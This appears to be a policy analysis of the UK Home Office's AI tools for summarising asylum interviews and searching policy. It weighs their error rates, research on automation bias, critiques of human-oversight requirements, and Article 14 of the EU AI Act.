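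Even imperfect summaries might help on balance, because officials also overlook facts when they read 50 pages unaided. Let m₀ be the chance that an official misses an important fact without a summary, m₁ the chance with a summary that includes it, and m₂ the chance with a summary that omits it. If a share q of summaries omit the fact, the tool reduces the number of missed facts when

(1 − q)m₁ + q·m₂ < m₀

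This example assumes that officials miss the fact 10% of the time without the tool (m₀) and 3% of the time when the summary includes it (m₁). If 9% of summaries omit the fact, the tool helps as long as officials given those summaries miss it less than 81% of the time (m₂). If 15% of summaries omit it, the limit falls to 50%. The pilot does not provide an estimate of m₂.

An improvement on average could still leave some claimants worse off. The model may summarise certain kinds of testimony badly. Johari (2026), a law lecturer, argues that this risk is greatest for people whose language and culture are furthest from the model's training data. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in the pilot, but said the numbers were too small to test all groups.

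### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how large m₂ could be. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students missed it 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

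The first result more closely resembles the case of an incomplete summary, because the students had the information in front of them but had come to expect the aid to point it out.

Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong.

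| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists caught between 20% and 46% of the errors, far below the 80% assumed for single answers in the section on errors and costs. Experience helped a great deal, which is worrying for an asylum service whose officials often leave within a year. However, the radiologists saw a suggested verdict, whereas the Home Office's tools supply only information.

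In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. This comparison differs from the one in the flight experiment, however. An official could trust a human colleague's summary just as much and miss the same facts, so replacing the model with a junior official would not necessarily solve the problem.

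### When people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combining people with AI. It covers 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, where a negative number means the combination did worse.

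| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – on decision tasks | −0.27 |
| – on tasks that create something, such as text | +0.19 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination typically did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, because only about a tenth of the 370 measured effects came from such tasks. Explanations from the AI did not significantly affect the combination's performance.

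The contrast between the last two rows is the most useful result for designing a pipeline. When people are better than the AI at a task overall, they also seem better at judging when to follow it. The cancer trial fits this pattern, since coordinators were more accurate than the AI and improved further with its help. When the AI is better, people tend to overrule it in cases it got right.

It is hard to tell which of these rows applies to asylum because no agreed reference standard exists for whether someone would face persecution. Tribunal decisions are the closest substitute, but they cover only the claims that people appeal. According to Tuckett, the Home Office also lost the ability to send appeal outcomes back to its decision-making offices when it changed computer systems. Without that feedback, neither officials nor developers can easily learn when to trust the tools.

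### The objections and the government's reply

The Open Rights Group's lawyers object that the summary tool generates new text when it could index the existing text. They warn that models can neglect the middle of a long document, misread ambiguous statements and miss what a speaker implies. They call a 9% error rate "worryingly high" for decisions that could return someone to persecution, and note that the published figures do not separate invented facts from omissions.

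The lawyers also criticise the Home Office for not showing the summary to the claimant before the decision. Showing every summary to claimants and their advisers would take time, and many would need a translation, but these are the people most likely to notice that something important is missing. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that Foxglove, another campaign group, asked for a halt to the roll-out until the government explained how it would deal with the errors. The Home Office also refused Foxglove's request for the tool's equality assessment.

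The government's main reply is that officials still make the decisions. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) says that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. A week earlier, the minister told Parliament that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the pilots' methods.

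Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the claimed saving of 23 minutes conflicts with the duty to read everything. Because the time was saved on reviewing transcripts, he concludes that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This conclusion is too strong, because an official who already knows the outline of a case may read the transcript faster without skipping anything, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Faster reading could also be less careful, however, and the Home Office did not measure which passages officials read or what they remembered.

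### The position in late 2026

Officials now use both tools routinely. The Home Office finished rolling out the policy search in July 2025 and began using the summary tool nationally in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. A current model might make fewer errors, but the Home Office would need to test it on real transcripts to know.

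Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. At first review, 45 (22%) failed. A second review covered 56 summaries, 30 of which failed (15% of the original 203). According to Illingworth, 139 passed the first review, which leaves 19 with no published result.

Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standard has changed. Illingworth quotes a Home Office reply showing that a summary now fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score on that alone does not fail it. An accurate, easy-to-follow summary could therefore pass even if it leaves out the fact that should decide the claim.

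The Open Rights Group stresses that specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries, a figure that assumes one summary for each of roughly 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 still gives a reasonable estimate of the error rate, to within about six percentage points either way. The bigger concern is that the purpose of checking has changed. In the pilot, specialists reviewed every summary and removed the faulty ones, which is stage review. In the national system they check only a sample, so almost all faulty summaries reach an official. The pilot's findings on time and quality therefore came from a process with a safeguard that the national system lacks.

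Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If officials had used just 1,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 150 faulty ones. Many officials who notice an error probably don't report it, so seven reports are weak evidence of how many they catch. The minister confirmed in August that testing of the policy search tool had stopped.

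It is also unclear whether the 23-minute saving has led to faster decisions nationally. The Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. These figures do not show that the tools slowed officials down, since staff turnover or a smaller backlog could also explain them.

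The Home Office still does not tell claimants whether officials used AI on their case. As of October, it planned no independent audit, and it has not published the summary tool's prompts, which leaves outsiders little to examine. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled that the department could withhold material about the pilots' evaluation.

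The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Suspension would stop the known errors but might push some officials towards worse tools. In Tuckett's survey, 15% of respondents had used AI other than the two approved tools, and inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. An audit with planted omissions would be more useful than either side's current evidence, because it would measure the error that officials are supposed to catch.

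### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that they generally relied on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people do this poorly. He argues that these policies can therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can cite human oversight to justify adopting a tool and then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

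An MP asked how the Home Office would keep incomplete summaries from reaching officials. Norris began the answer with the principle of having a "human in the loop", but that human is the official whom the summary might mislead. The answer also mentioned feedback and quality checks.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review the proposal before the agency goes ahead. By this standard, the Home Office should not have introduced the summaries nationally until it had measured how often officials catch faulty ones.

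Other researchers accept much of the evidence but think that better design can make oversight effective. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes people who help make a decision from people who correct it afterwards. He argues for designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. An asylum official with a productivity target has a reason to trust the summary, so whoever audits the summaries should not share that target.

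In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues set out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Asylum officials meet the first condition because they make the decision. Their access to information is weaker because the summary gives no page references, so checking one sentence may mean searching the whole transcript. Adding references would make false statements much easier to catch, but it would not reveal omissions, because a fact missing from the summary would have no reference.

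Green's critique is most convincing where an agency offers oversight as a substitute for testing the tool. It is a weaker reason to drop oversight requirements, because agencies might keep the same tools with even fewer checks. Green's proposal avoids this problem by requiring evidence before an agency adopts a tool.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Its AI Act does not bind the Home Office, but it covers asylum authorities in EU countries. It classifies as high-risk the systems that help them examine asylum claims, including those that assess the reliability of evidence. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

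- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements go beyond keeping a person in the process, but they set no minimum for the share of omissions officials must catch. An authority could train officials about automation bias and let them ignore any summary, yet still not know how many omissions they notice. The flight experiment suggests that access to the right information is not enough by itself.

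Article 14(5) requires two people to separately verify a result only when it comes from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Johari criticises an exception that lets countries waive this rule in asylum or migration work when it would be disproportionate. Even without the exception, the rule would not require a second person to check an interview summary.

Article 6 contains a more relevant gap, an exemption for some systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk. An authority might argue that summarising an interview is preparatory, much as the Home Office describes its tool as an aid. That argument would be weak if the summary materially influenced the decision, and the pilots did not measure whether it did.

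These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Johari reports that the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk asylum systems. He argues that authorities must still produce an accurate record in the meantime, because international law already forbids them to return people to persecution and they cannot tell who is at risk if the account is distorted.
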